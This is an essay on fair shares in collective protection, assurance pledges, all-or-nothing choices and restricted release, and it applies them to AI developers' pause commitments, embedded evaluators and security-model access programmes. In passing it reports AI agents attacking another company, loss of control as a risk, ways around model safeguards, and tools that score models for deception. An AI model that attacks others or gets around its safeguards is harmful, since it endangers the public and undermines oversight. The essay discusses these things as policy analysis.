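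Suppose two children are drowning in a shallow pond and two adults are standing beside it. One adult walks away. The other rescues one child and could easily rescue the second. If one child was his fair share, Murphy's cap seems to allow him to leave. Hardly anyone would accept this, because the second child has as strong a claim to rescue as the first.

*Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) argues that Murphy's complaint about unfairness counts against his own view. If willing helpers shouldn't suffer because of other people's failings, neither should the people who need help, who usually have far more to lose. At the port, either two firms each pay an extra $10m or 16 more people die. Both outcomes are unfair to people who did nothing wrong, but the deaths are much worse.

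David Miller's *Taking up the slack?* discusses cases where people could avert a harm together and each knows their fair share, but some shirk. Miller thinks responsibility for the undone work stays with the shirkers. That seems right about blame, since the port's residents have a stronger complaint against the two refusers than against anyone else. But it doesn't settle what the willing firms owe the residents. If a father stands by while his child drowns in a pond, he is the most to blame, but a stranger who is there must still rescue the child.

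Finley, in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts part of each view. The willing firms must take up the slack, but the refusers wrong them by unfairly leaving it to them, which Finley calls "burden dumping". The refusers also wrong the people they fail to help. Finley thinks the willing firms must take up the slack only up to the most that a duty of rescue could cost them anyway, so they needn't always take up all of it. Suppose that limit is $25m for each firm.

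| How many firms refuse | What each of the others must pay to buy the system | Murphy | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $10m | Must pay | Must pay |
| **One** | $13.3m | Needn't pay the extra $3.3m | Must pay |
| **Two** | $20m | Needn't pay the extra $10m | Must pay |
| **Three** | $40m | Needn't pay the extra $30m | Needn't pay, because $40m is over the limit |

Finley's view is more convincing when lives are at stake. It also explains why the two willing firms could fairly ask each firm that refused for $10m afterwards. Murphy's view is more plausible when less is at stake. If the system only warned people about bad smells, a firm that had paid its share could reasonably tell the residents to seek the rest from the other firms.

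### Pledges that bind only if enough is promised

Even a firm that accepts Finley's view risks wasting its money. If it pays $20m and the other willing firm pays only $10m, the combined $30m buys nothing. If it thinks the other firm is 60% likely to pay $20m, it faces an estimated 40% chance of wasting its own $20m.

An assurance pledge removes this risk. Each firm promises an amount, and the promises bind only if they add up to at least $40m. If they don't, each firm keeps its money and can buy alarms instead. The pledge doesn't settle the dispute between Murphy and Finley, because two firms that each promise only their fair share will still be $20m short. But a firm that refuses to sign can no longer say it was afraid of wasting its money.

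A pledge can also change what the reluctant firms do. Suppose the system would save each firm $15m by preventing interruptions to its own business. If all four know that nobody will pay more than $10m, the project will fail if any firm refuses. A firm that refuses would save $10m but lose $15m, so even a selfish firm should sign. Hume's two neighbours are in the same position, since each knows that their meadow won't be drained unless he does his part.

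This changes if two firms announce that they'll pay up to $20m each. The other two can then refuse to pay and still get their $15m. By offering too early to cover a shortfall, the willing firms may cause one. This is probably the best practical argument for Murphy's cap, but it depends on how much the refusers stand to gain. If the system were worth only $4m to each of them, they wouldn't pay $10m even to save the project.

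The willing firms should probably begin by asking all four firms to pledge $10m by a certain date, and make up any shortfall only if that fails. The others may expect this and hold out. But if the willing firms let the project fail just to teach the others a lesson, the residents will suffer.

### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

Some public goods have no threshold. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods that depend on everyone's total effort from those that depend on the weakest or best single contribution.

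When *total effort* matters, a firm's share does some good whatever the others do. Suppose each of the four firms is due to spend $10m on safety patrols, which prevent one death for every $2m. If two firms drop out, each of the others still prevents five deaths, so neither can say that its contribution has become pointless. The only dispute is whether each must pay for more than its share.

Hirshleifer's example of a *weakest-link* good is the sea wall around a low island, where each owner maintains a stretch. The water comes in over the lowest stretch, so raising any other is useless. Something similar may be true if four firms each hold the recipe for a nerve agent. If three have excellent locks and the fourth leaves its door open, a thief will go to the fourth, so better locks at the other three won't protect anyone.

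To take up the slack here, a careful firm might therefore have to pay for its rival's locks, train its guards or tell the authorities about the open door. It shouldn't remove its own locks in the meantime. Removing them would do no harm in the simplest version of the model, but real thieves don't always know which door is open, and the fourth firm might close it tomorrow.

When only the *best shot* matters, one firm's success is enough to protect everyone. Suppose one of four firms could develop an antidote for $16m, a second could do it for $30m, and the other two couldn't do it at all. The first firm should develop the antidote and the other three should pay it $4m each, rather than each firm doing a quarter of the work in its own laboratory.

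If the others won't pay, the first firm's cost rises from $4m to $16m, which is still below Finley's limit of $25m in this example. If the first firm refuses to do the work, the task passes to the second firm, whose cost of $30m is too much for it to bear alone. The best-placed firm's refusal can therefore leave the public without any antidote, even if all the others are willing to pay their $4m.

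### What experiments show

These arguments don't show how often people help when others might not. In the experiment with ten students and a common pot, contributions fall as the game is repeated, though not to zero. One explanation is that the students slowly learn that they do better by contributing less. Another is that many of them are *conditional cooperators*, who contribute if others do.

In 2001, the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr tested this by asking students how much they would contribute for each average amount the rest of their group might give. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, though many of them gave a little less than the others' average. About three in ten gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave.

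Contributions can collapse even when most players are willing to do nearly as much as everyone else. Suppose three of the ten students never contribute, and the other seven always give 90% of the previous round's average. If the average starts at €5, it falls to €3.15 in the next round, then to €1.98 and €1.25. Contributions in real groups usually decline more slowly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1984 experiment in which people contributed more when the threshold was higher but were less likely to reach it. Larger groups also sometimes contribute more, contrary to what economists expected. Outside the laboratory, listeners to a public radio station pledged more when they heard that another donor had given a large amount, and they were more likely to give again the next year. This suggests that a generous first contribution can encourage others to give, at least when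 they hear about it.

Government spending can discourage private contributions, which economists call *crowding out*. Studies of American public radio found that each extra dollar from the government reduced private giving by only 12 to 19 cents. At the same rate, a $20m grant to the port would reduce private contributions by $2.4m to $3.8m. The grant would still be good value for a measure that improves with every dollar, but a loss of $2.4m could leave a threshold good just short of the funding it needs.

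These percentages are not a reliable basis for predicting what companies will do. A student decides alone, in secret, what to do with a few euros from the experimenter, and her contribution doesn't help another player take her customers. Managers spend other people's money and often compete with the firms they are supposed to cooperate with, which should make them contribute less. But companies also have names and reputations, and they can talk to each other and sign contracts, which should make them contribute more. The experiments are better evidence that certain things matter, such as whether people can see what others give, than of how much they matter to a company.

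None of this shows what a firm owes, either. If companies typically paid half their fair share, that wouldn't make half the right amount. A conditional cooperator may have a good reason for holding back, such as the risk of wasting her money, or a bad one, such as resentment at giving more than her neighbour. But experiments can help a firm judge whether its contribution will lead others to contribute, and so how much good it is likely to do.

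### Why AI developers find it hard to go first

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies when all three worked at OpenAI. They thought many developers would prefer to take fewer risks but might cut corners to avoid falling behind. Five things make cooperation more likely:

- *High trust:* developers expect each other to cooperate.
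- *Shared upside:* they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- *Low exposure:* a developer that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- *Low advantage:* a developer doesn't gain much by taking advantage of others' cooperation.
- *Shared downside:* they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

An assurance pledge works mainly by lowering exposure. At the port, a firm that signs one loses nothing if the others stay out.

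Askell and colleagues chose to consider a pessimistic case, in which companies care only about profit and gain at least a moderate advantage by being first. They doubted that companies care only about profit, and warned that treating them as if they did could make it true. They also accepted that being first may not be worth much, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. A developer that blames competition for a risky decision should therefore be able to say what it would have lost by waiting.

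AI developers have made two kinds of promise that differ sharply on these factors. Before 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, but it weakened that promise in February 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

| | Pausing development alone | Admitting evaluators alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | It may be hard to check that rivals have paused | Evaluators can say publicly what access they had |
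| **Gain if all do it** | More time to make systems safe | Better public knowledge of the risks |
| **Exposure** | Possibly the company's lead, customers and staff | Staff time, embarrassment and some risk of leaks |
| **Advantage to a rival that doesn't** | Possibly large | Probably small |
| **Loss if nobody does it** | A higher risk of disaster | The public must rely on what companies say about themselves |

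### Anthropic's promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping the risks of its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

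Some promises remain unconditional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, for example, Anthropic will maintain at least its existing level of protection against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists an appendix containing commitments that depend on competitors.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Participants in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, disagreed about whether the earlier policy had ever meant pausing alone. One thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as having an unstated exception for when other companies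 carried on. Anthropic itself describes the old commitments as applying regardless of what others did, which supports this reading.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. The company said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

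Whether one developer's pause would backfire depends on how much it raises the risk from others. Suppose two developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster this year, for a total risk of just under 4%. If one pauses and the other carries on as before, the total risk falls to 2%. The pause makes things worse only if it nearly doubles the other developer's risk, perhaps because that developer hires the first one's researchers and no longer benefits from its safety work.

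With ten such developers, the total risk is about 18%. If one pauses, a rise from 2% to about 2.2% in the risk from each of the other nine is enough to cancel the benefit. So Anthropic's argument becomes stronger as the number of capable rivals grows. It is also stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a criminal can use whichever model has the worst safeguards, safety is close to a weakest-link good, and one company's pause may achieve little. But if a company might lose control of its own model, pausing removes a risk whatever its rivals do.

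The company also creates that second kind of risk itself, so its duty to prevent it is stricter than a duty to help. Murphy's cap would not excuse the company from this duty, because a company that avoids endangering people isn't doing part of somebody else's job.

The appendix on competitors resembles an assurance pledge but gives much less assurance. At the port, everyone can see whether the promises add up to $40m. Anthropic's conditional commitments apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, but there is no agreed total or list of signatories to show when that condition is met. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have to guess whether Anthropic would follow.

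In November, the company did hold back alone. Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, the delay lasts six weeks, until January, when the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. This shows that competition left the company some room to act, but it doesn't refute the February argument, because a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause in development.

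### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to do the same.

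It makes sense for a company to promise unilaterally to allow independent reports on its models, because such a report is useful to the public even if no other company allows one.

Both companies found the promise hard to carry out. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that in early October both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this wasn't an accurate account of all its discussions. On 15 October it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

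The terms differ, as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (Reuters) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records, and conversations with staff |
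| **Publication** | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| **What employees say** | METR has asked developers to allow private interviews | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but concludes it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist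 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's work at OpenAI will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote. On these terms, Altman's critics seem to be right, since employees are rarely allowed to discuss their work only with approved colleagues while being unable to read those colleagues' messages.

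Anthropic's arrangement also limits what evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some other evaluators, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, also need Anthropic's approval to publish.

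Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to spend at least $1bn over five years on building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. A pool would let developers share the cost, as the port firms could, and would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they judge. Until a pool exists, developers that pay nothing may later hire evaluators whom Anthropic's money helped to train.

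### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic's example?

Amodei thinks that one company's good practice puts pressure on the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a unilateral commitment does good beyond its direct effects, much as a large donation to a radio station leads other people to donate.

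Altman's pledge fits this account, and so does what followed, since conditional cooperators often give slightly less than the person they copy. But it is hard to say how much Anthropic's commitment achieved, because OpenAI was also under other pressure. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and in September leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which called for independent assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the new programme to the Accord.

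In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages competitors to build dangerous systems faster. Amodei accepts that his company has more influence on safety when it leads, and that leading speeds up the field. A company that counts its influence on rivals in its favour should also count the harm of speeding them up.

### When a rival's conduct is an excuse

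When a firm fails to take a protective measure, it is often because its competitors wouldn't take it either. That reason excuses the firm only if its competitors' conduct made the measure useless or too costly.

At the port, a firm has no duty to put $20m into the system if the other willing firm has pulled out, because the money would buy nothing. It may still have to buy alarms. If the other willing firm is ready to pay, the two refusals don't excuse the firm from paying, since $20m is within the limit and would still buy the system. The willing firm also needs to have offered a conditional pledge, because otherwise it doesn't know that the others would have refused.

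Anthropic could have an excuse for not pausing if a pause would have increased the total risk. Losing customers would not be a sufficient excuse, at least where its own models create the danger. Since the company can't prove in advance what its rivals would do, it should explain its estimate and let outsiders check it.

The case is different for evaluators. If Anthropic cut METR's access to match what OpenAI allows, OpenAI's behaviour would explain the decision but not excuse it, because METR's findings would have been just as useful to the public regardless of what OpenAI allowed. OpenAI has even less of an excuse for offering less than it promised, because the rival it had agreed to match went ahead without settled standards.

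A firm that says competition prevents it from acting should also support rules that would bind its competitors. Amodei now proposes legislation that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. If a company said its rivals forced it to take a risk and then lobbied against a reasonable law that would have restrained them all, its explanation would be hard to believe.

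Withholding information from rivals can sometimes protect the public too. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. If those developers would use the information to build more dangerous systems, keeping it secret could make people safer. Secrecy would also protect Anthropic's lead, and people who can't see the evidence can't tell how much of it the company withheld for that reason.

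## Open to all, priced or restricted?

A firm that decides to make a protective measure must also decide who gets it and on what terms. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare two inventions whose owners made very different choices.

### The forceps and the seat belt

In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that helped deliver babies in difficult births. Until then, doctors could offer little except caesareans, which often killed the mother, and other desperate operations. The Chamberlens kept the design secret for over a century, hiding the instrument in bags and under drapes when they used it.

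The Chamberlen family was willing to sell the secret of its obstetrical forceps. Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 to look for a buyer. According to Phillips (1935), in *Men-Midwives of the past*, he tried to prove himself by delivering a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician of the day, but failed and fatally ruptured her uterus. The Science Museum Group thinks Hugh sold the design to a Dutch obstetrician in 1692, and its *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps* describes the design as common knowledge by the 1730s. A man later found several of the instruments in a closet in the family's old house in Essex, along with a petition to the House of Commons. According to *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, the petition lamented how many women died at the hands of ignorant midwives and hinted that the family would disclose its method for money.

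Phillips writes that the Chamberlens "will never be forgiven" for withholding what suffering women needed. This seems fair, because the family knew how their secrecy harmed other people and would have lost only money by ending it. But if Parliament ever saw the petition, it seems a public payment could have ended the secrecy much earlier.

Nobody knows how many people died because of the secret. History Today (2025) says only that many did. An estimate would depend on when somebody else would have invented the forceps and how quickly doctors would have learned to use them, since a published design helps a woman in labour only if somebody nearby can use it. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn independently invented a similar device, which he demonstrated in 1723. Chapman gave the first published account in *An essay on the improvement of midwifery* in 1733, but the Science Museum Group notes that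 the forceps still took time to come into wide use.

In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the three-point seat belt that cars still have. Earlier belts let people's bodies twist and their heads hit the inside of the car. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that the new belt halved the rate of injury in accidents, and that Volvo filed an "open" patent so that other carmakers could use the design without paying. They estimate that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States.

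Volvo's "open" patent was an ordinary American patent, obtained in 1962. What mattered was that Volvo let its rivals use the design for free. The number of lives saved is based partly on Charles Kahane's 2015 estimate for the US road safety agency that seat belts saved about 330,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. That total covers every kind of belt, including lap belts.

More importantly, the estimate counts lives saved by belts, including those that would have been saved without Volvo's generosity. The American patent would have expired in 1979 anyway. In the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a belt, and use rose steeply only after states began to require it in 1984. So most of these lives were saved when any carmaker could have copied the belt for free, whatever Volvo had decided in 1959.

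Volvo's decision not to charge a royalty saved lives only if a royalty would have slowed the belt's spread. Suppose three-point belts were saving 1,000 American lives a year by the late 1970s, and a royalty would have delayed this by three years. The decision would then have saved about 3,000 lives. That would be an excellent result for a forgone royalty, but only about 1% of the number people usually quote. The figure could be higher if governments would have hesitated to require a design that one company controlled.

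### The all-or-nothing problem

Volvo needed a good belt for its own cars, so it would probably have paid for the design anyway. Other firms face a similar choice. Suppose a firm could make either of two versions of a safety measure, each costing $5m and bringing in the same revenue. One version protects only the firm's customers and prevents two deaths. The other protects everyone and prevents the same two deaths plus eight among outsiders. The $5m is such a large sacrifice for this firm that it may make neither.

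Choosing the customers-only version seems wrong, because the firm would leave eight people to die and gain nothing by it. But if the firm makes nothing, all ten die, and that is supposed to be permissible.

The philosopher Joe Horton named this the *all or nothing problem* in 2017. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sets out Horton's example. Two children face a deadly threat, and a bystander can save one or both of them by sacrificing her arms. Two claims about her seem right:

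- She may do nothing, because losing her arms is such a large sacrifice.
- She may not save only one child, because saving both would cost her no more.

Horton points out that these claims seem to imply that she ought to save neither child rather than only one. The inference relies on the seemingly obvious principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, a person ought to do the permissible one. Yet the conclusion is terrible advice for someone who dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other. The same reasoning would mean that a board that refuses to protect outsiders ought to let its customers die too.

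Horton's solution is that she may do nothing only if she is unwilling to make the sacrifice. A woman who is ready to lose her arms to save one child can't cite that loss as a reason for not saving both. Likewise, a board that has approved the $5m can't cite that cost as a reason for not protecting the eight outsiders.

Pummer raises two difficulties for Horton's solution. First, if being willing to make a sacrifice removes the permission not to make it, nobody who makes a sacrifice for others goes beyond their duty. Merck would have been required to develop its river blindness drug simply because it was willing to. Second, the solution treats similar people differently and requires less of those who are unwilling to make sacrifices, whereas Pummer says that morality presumably "does not ask less of scrooges". Suppose two firms decide against the measure, one after agonising over it and the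 other without a second thought. If the first was willing to pay until the moment it decided, it acted wrongly and the indifferent firm didn't.

His own solution is to reject the principle that sounds obvious, and he uses a more extreme example to support this. A person can save 100 children by pressing a button, but will then fall into a pit of hot coals and die in agony. A second button would do the same and also save another child from losing a foot. She is permitted to press neither. Pressing the first button would be wrong, since pressing the second would harm her no more. But nobody should conclude that, if she isn't going to save the foot, she ought to let the 100 children die.

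Pummer replaces the principle with *conditional permissions*. A conditional obligation says what a person ought to do given that she isn't going to do something else. For example, someone who isn't going to say anything nice ought to say nothing. A conditional permission leaves her a choice. The bystander ought to save both children or neither, but if she isn't going to save both, she may save one or neither. Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, discuss a related principle that someone who rejects one of her only two permissible options must take the other. They treat cases like this one as apparent counterexamples.

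So the firm ought to protect everyone or make nothing, but if it won't protect everyone, it may still protect its customers. The customers-only version is therefore only conditionally permissible, and the eight outsiders can still complain. If the firm could also make a version for one region that prevented six deaths, again for $5m, Pummer's view would rank the choices. A firm that refused to protect everyone could make the regional version or nothing, and only a firm that also refused to make the regional version could protect just its customers.

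Pummer's answer is the most useful for judging a firm, because a critic can then demand that the firm open the measure to everyone without implying that making nothing would have been better.

### Is choosing the smaller benefit really wrong?

Some philosophers deny that people who choose to benefit others must do as much as they can. *Something Is Okay!* argues that they may do less, in which case the problem doesn't arise. It also argues that someone who makes sacrifices to improve her health isn't thereby obliged to become as healthy as she can.

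That comparison is a weak guide to this case because the firm would be letting eight other people die, while a woman who could have become fitter for the same effort has let down only herself.

Sinclair (2018) makes a deeper objection in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?* He thinks Horton and Pummer assume that people must do as much good as they can unless the sacrifice involved excuses them. He calls this "half-hearted" non-consequentialism and recommends a thoroughgoing kind, which doesn't start from a presumption in favour of the best result. On that approach, a firm doesn't need an excuse whenever it could have done more good with its money. Sinclair accepts that someone who helps one person may have to help others too, if they have a claim to be helped and helping them requires no further sacrifice, but he resists this conclusion for benefits that no one has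 a claim to.

The strength of the outsiders' need therefore matters. If the open version would save eight lives, Sinclair's objection probably doesn't help the firm. If it would spare eight people a minor inconvenience, the firm may be free to do no more than please its customers.

Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, defend a broader principle, that it is wrong to make a sacrifice for a lesser good when the same sacrifice would achieve a greater one. They admit that this is controversial. It would require a firm spending $5m on any good cause to look for the best use of $5m in the world, usually a health charity in a poor country. The argument for opening the measure doesn't need such a strong principle. The open version protects everyone the restricted version protects, plus eight more people, so nobody loses by it.

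The case is different if the versions protect different people. Suppose $5m could prevent either the two customers' deaths or eight outsiders' deaths, but not both. Pummer thinks that a person who sacrifices her arms must not save one child when she could save five others, but only if all else is equal. All else isn't equal here, because a firm usually owes its customers a safe product.

### When opening the measure costs extra

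Wider release usually costs money, since the firm may have to translate instructions, answer questions from strangers or adapt the measure to other companies' products. If this work cost $50,000 and prevented eight more deaths, the firm would pay $6,250 per death prevented. It can't object that $5m is too much to ask, because it has already decided to spend that money. To refuse wider release, it would have to justify letting eight more people die to save $50,000, and it almost certainly can't.

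If opening the measure to everyone costs another $5m, the firm has a much stronger case for restricting it to customers. It was permitted to refuse to spend $5m to save ten people, so it may surely refuse to spend a second $5m to save only eight. At some point between $50,000 and $5m, the extra cost becomes high enough to justify protecting only the customers. The rescue principles set different thresholds, as they did for the valve tool.

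Lost revenue is also a cost. Suppose customers would pay an extra $3m for the measure if they couldn't get it for free. The restricted version then costs the firm $2m and the open one $5m, so wider release costs $3m more. This is the most common reason firms give for restricting a measure, and it's often a reasonable one. But a firm that relies on it should ask whether it could earn the $3m in a way that leaves fewer people unprotected.

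### Recovering costs

Often it could. Suppose a tool cost $5m to make and 1,000 plants could use it. The 200 large plants would pay up to $40,000 each, and the 800 small ones would pay up to $2,000 each.

| Price | Revenue | Plants without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **$40,000 for all** | $8m | 800 |
| **$2,000 for all** | $2m | None |
| **$25,000 for large plants, free for small ones** | $5m | None |

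A single high price earns the most, but it leaves people near 800 plants unprotected. Under the split price, the firm recovers its costs and everyone gets protection. The small plants would not pay $40,000 anyway, so the firm gains nothing directly by excluding them. It only needs a way to stop large plants from posing as small ones.

The firm might reply that charging high prices can't be wrong, since buyers are better off than if it had never made the tool. Philosophers discuss the same argument about sweatshops, whose workers may gain from jobs that seem exploitative. Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, thinks this puzzle and the all-or-nothing problem have a common answer, although Horton thinks they don't. If Muñoz is right, a deal can be wrong even when refusing to deal would be permissible and would leave the other party worse off.

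A fair price can be well above what the tool itself cost, because the firm also has to pay for its failed projects. If each project costs $5m and only half of them work, each success has to earn about $10m for the firm to break even. But the firm should be able to explain the difference between the price and the tool's cost.

### Rewarding invention

People invent more if they expect a reward, and some of those inventions will protect people who aren't yet at risk. This is a reason to let inventors restrict their inventions for a time. It's a poor defence of the Chamberlens, since from 1624 English law offered inventors a monopoly of up to 14 years, and the family kept its forceps secret for more than a century.

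A monopoly is also only one way to reward an inventor. A government could have bought the forceps for the nation, as the petition hinted, and every midwife could then have learned to use them. Buying works well when the measure already exists and everyone can see what it is worth. It is harder to set a price for something that nobody has invented yet, or that the inventor won't let the buyer inspect. Hugh Chamberlen faced the second problem in Paris, where he had to prove the forceps worked without revealing them.

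Patents don't have to exclude anyone. The discoverers of insulin sold their patent to the University of Toronto for a dollar each, and the university could then license manufacturers and control the quality of their insulin. Without a patent, a careless company could have sold insulin of the wrong strength, or another company could have patented a way of making it and shut everyone else out. So a firm that wants a measure to reach everybody may do better to keep some legal control of it than to put it in the public domain.

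### Keeping a tool from people who would misuse it

Unlike seat belts, some protective measures can do harm in the wrong hands, and a firm may owe it to outsiders to restrict them. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both those who repair the flaws and those who exploit them. Blomquist and colleagues describe a general conflict in AI between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of capabilities with military or security uses.

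Suppose open release of a tool would prevent ten deaths but enable attacks that kill four people, while restricting it to vetted users would prevent seven deaths and enable none. Restricting it does better, because open release prevents only six deaths on balance. It also means the firm doesn't enable four deaths, which would be harder to justify than failing to prevent three.

The claim that someone might misuse a protective measure is too easy to make, particularly for a firm that also makes money from restricting it. A critic should ask whether the people the firm is worried about could get something just as good elsewhere, whether the restriction would stop them, and whether the firm could publish most of the measure and hold back only the dangerous part. For instance, a developer could describe how it tests a model for dangerous knowledge, and what it found, without publishing the questions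 or answers.

### Whom each kind of restriction leaves unprotected

| Restriction | Who goes without | Does it prevent misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| **Price** | People who can't pay, and those who depend on them for protection | Hardly, since criminals may have money |
| **Licence terms** | People who can't or won't accept the terms, often competitors | Only among people who obey licences |
| **Delayed release** | Everyone outside the early group until the delay ends | Yes, until release or until criminals find a substitute |
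| **Vetted access** | Honest users whom the firm rejects, doesn't know or can't check | Yes, if the vetting is good and nobody leaks the tool |

A firm that fears misuse should not rely on a high price, which is more likely to exclude a rural hospital than a criminal gang. Vetting has a less obvious drawback, because it favours organisations the firm already knows, and those are usually big enough to have their own security staff. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may need the help more, yet have no lawyer to read the contract and no employer to vouch for her.

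The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Suppose a new tool can find 1,000 flaws in common software. If the firm releases it to everyone immediately, criminals can start exploiting all 1,000 before anybody has repaired them. If the firm gives software makers the tool 90 days earlier, they might repair 800 of the flaws, and users might install the repairs on three quarters of machines. When everyone else gets the tool, machines would then be exposed to an average of 400 flaws each, the 200 still unrepaired plus a quarter of the other 800.

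Now suppose criminals get an equally good tool from somewhere else after 30 days, when the software makers have repaired only 300 flaws. The average machine is then exposed to 775 flaws. For the last 60 days, the delay keeps the firm's tool from every defender outside the early group, even though criminals already have one as good. So a firm that delays release should keep checking what criminals can already do, and be ready to release early.

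### Early access for defenders

AI developers have faced this choice with models that are good at finding software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to large technology companies and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, instead of releasing it to the public. The company called the programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100m of free use. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also lets defenders use its models more fully for security work than the public can.

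Outsiders can benefit greatly from such programmes without using the models. If the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. If the flaw would have let a worm spread, people who don't install the update are safer too. In the terms used for the valve tool, these programmes restrict access but not the effect.

How much the public gains depends on which software the selected organisations maintain. A patient benefits if their hospital runs a current operating system, but probably not if it depends on an old scanner from a company that has closed, because nobody will write the repair. The remaining flaws are also likely to be concentrated in the products of smaller companies outside the programme. Free use of the model helps organisations in the programme find flaws, but a small team that suddenly receives 500 reports still has to make the repairs.

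These developers also build the models that make attacks easier, so giving defenders early access is partly a precaution against a risk the developers create, not simply a gift. If a company plans to release a model that could help attackers, it should give defenders enough time to prepare, and choose them by how many people they protect rather than how much business they bring.

### Sharing among members

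The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information with one another about threats, worrying capabilities and flaws in their systems, which makes that information a club good.

There is a good reason to restrict information to members when it describes a working way around a model's safeguards. If one developer discovers it, the others need to know at once, but publishing it would also tell criminals. The public benefits if the members then repair their models, even though it never hears about the problem.

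The reason for secrecy weakens with time. Once every member has repaired its model, secrecy mainly harms people outside the club: a start-up whose model has the same weakness, a company that runs an openly released model on its own computers, and researchers who want to know how often such problems occur. A sensible rule would be to share at once with members and any other developer known to be at risk, and to publish a general account after the repairs. Without some published record, outsiders can't tell whether the members share anything useful.

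### Open safety tools

Developers have released other tools for anyone to download and adapt. In October 2025, Anthropic published Petri, a program in which one AI model holds many test conversations with another and a third model scores them for behavior such as deception. The same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reads a written policy and judges whether a text breaks it.

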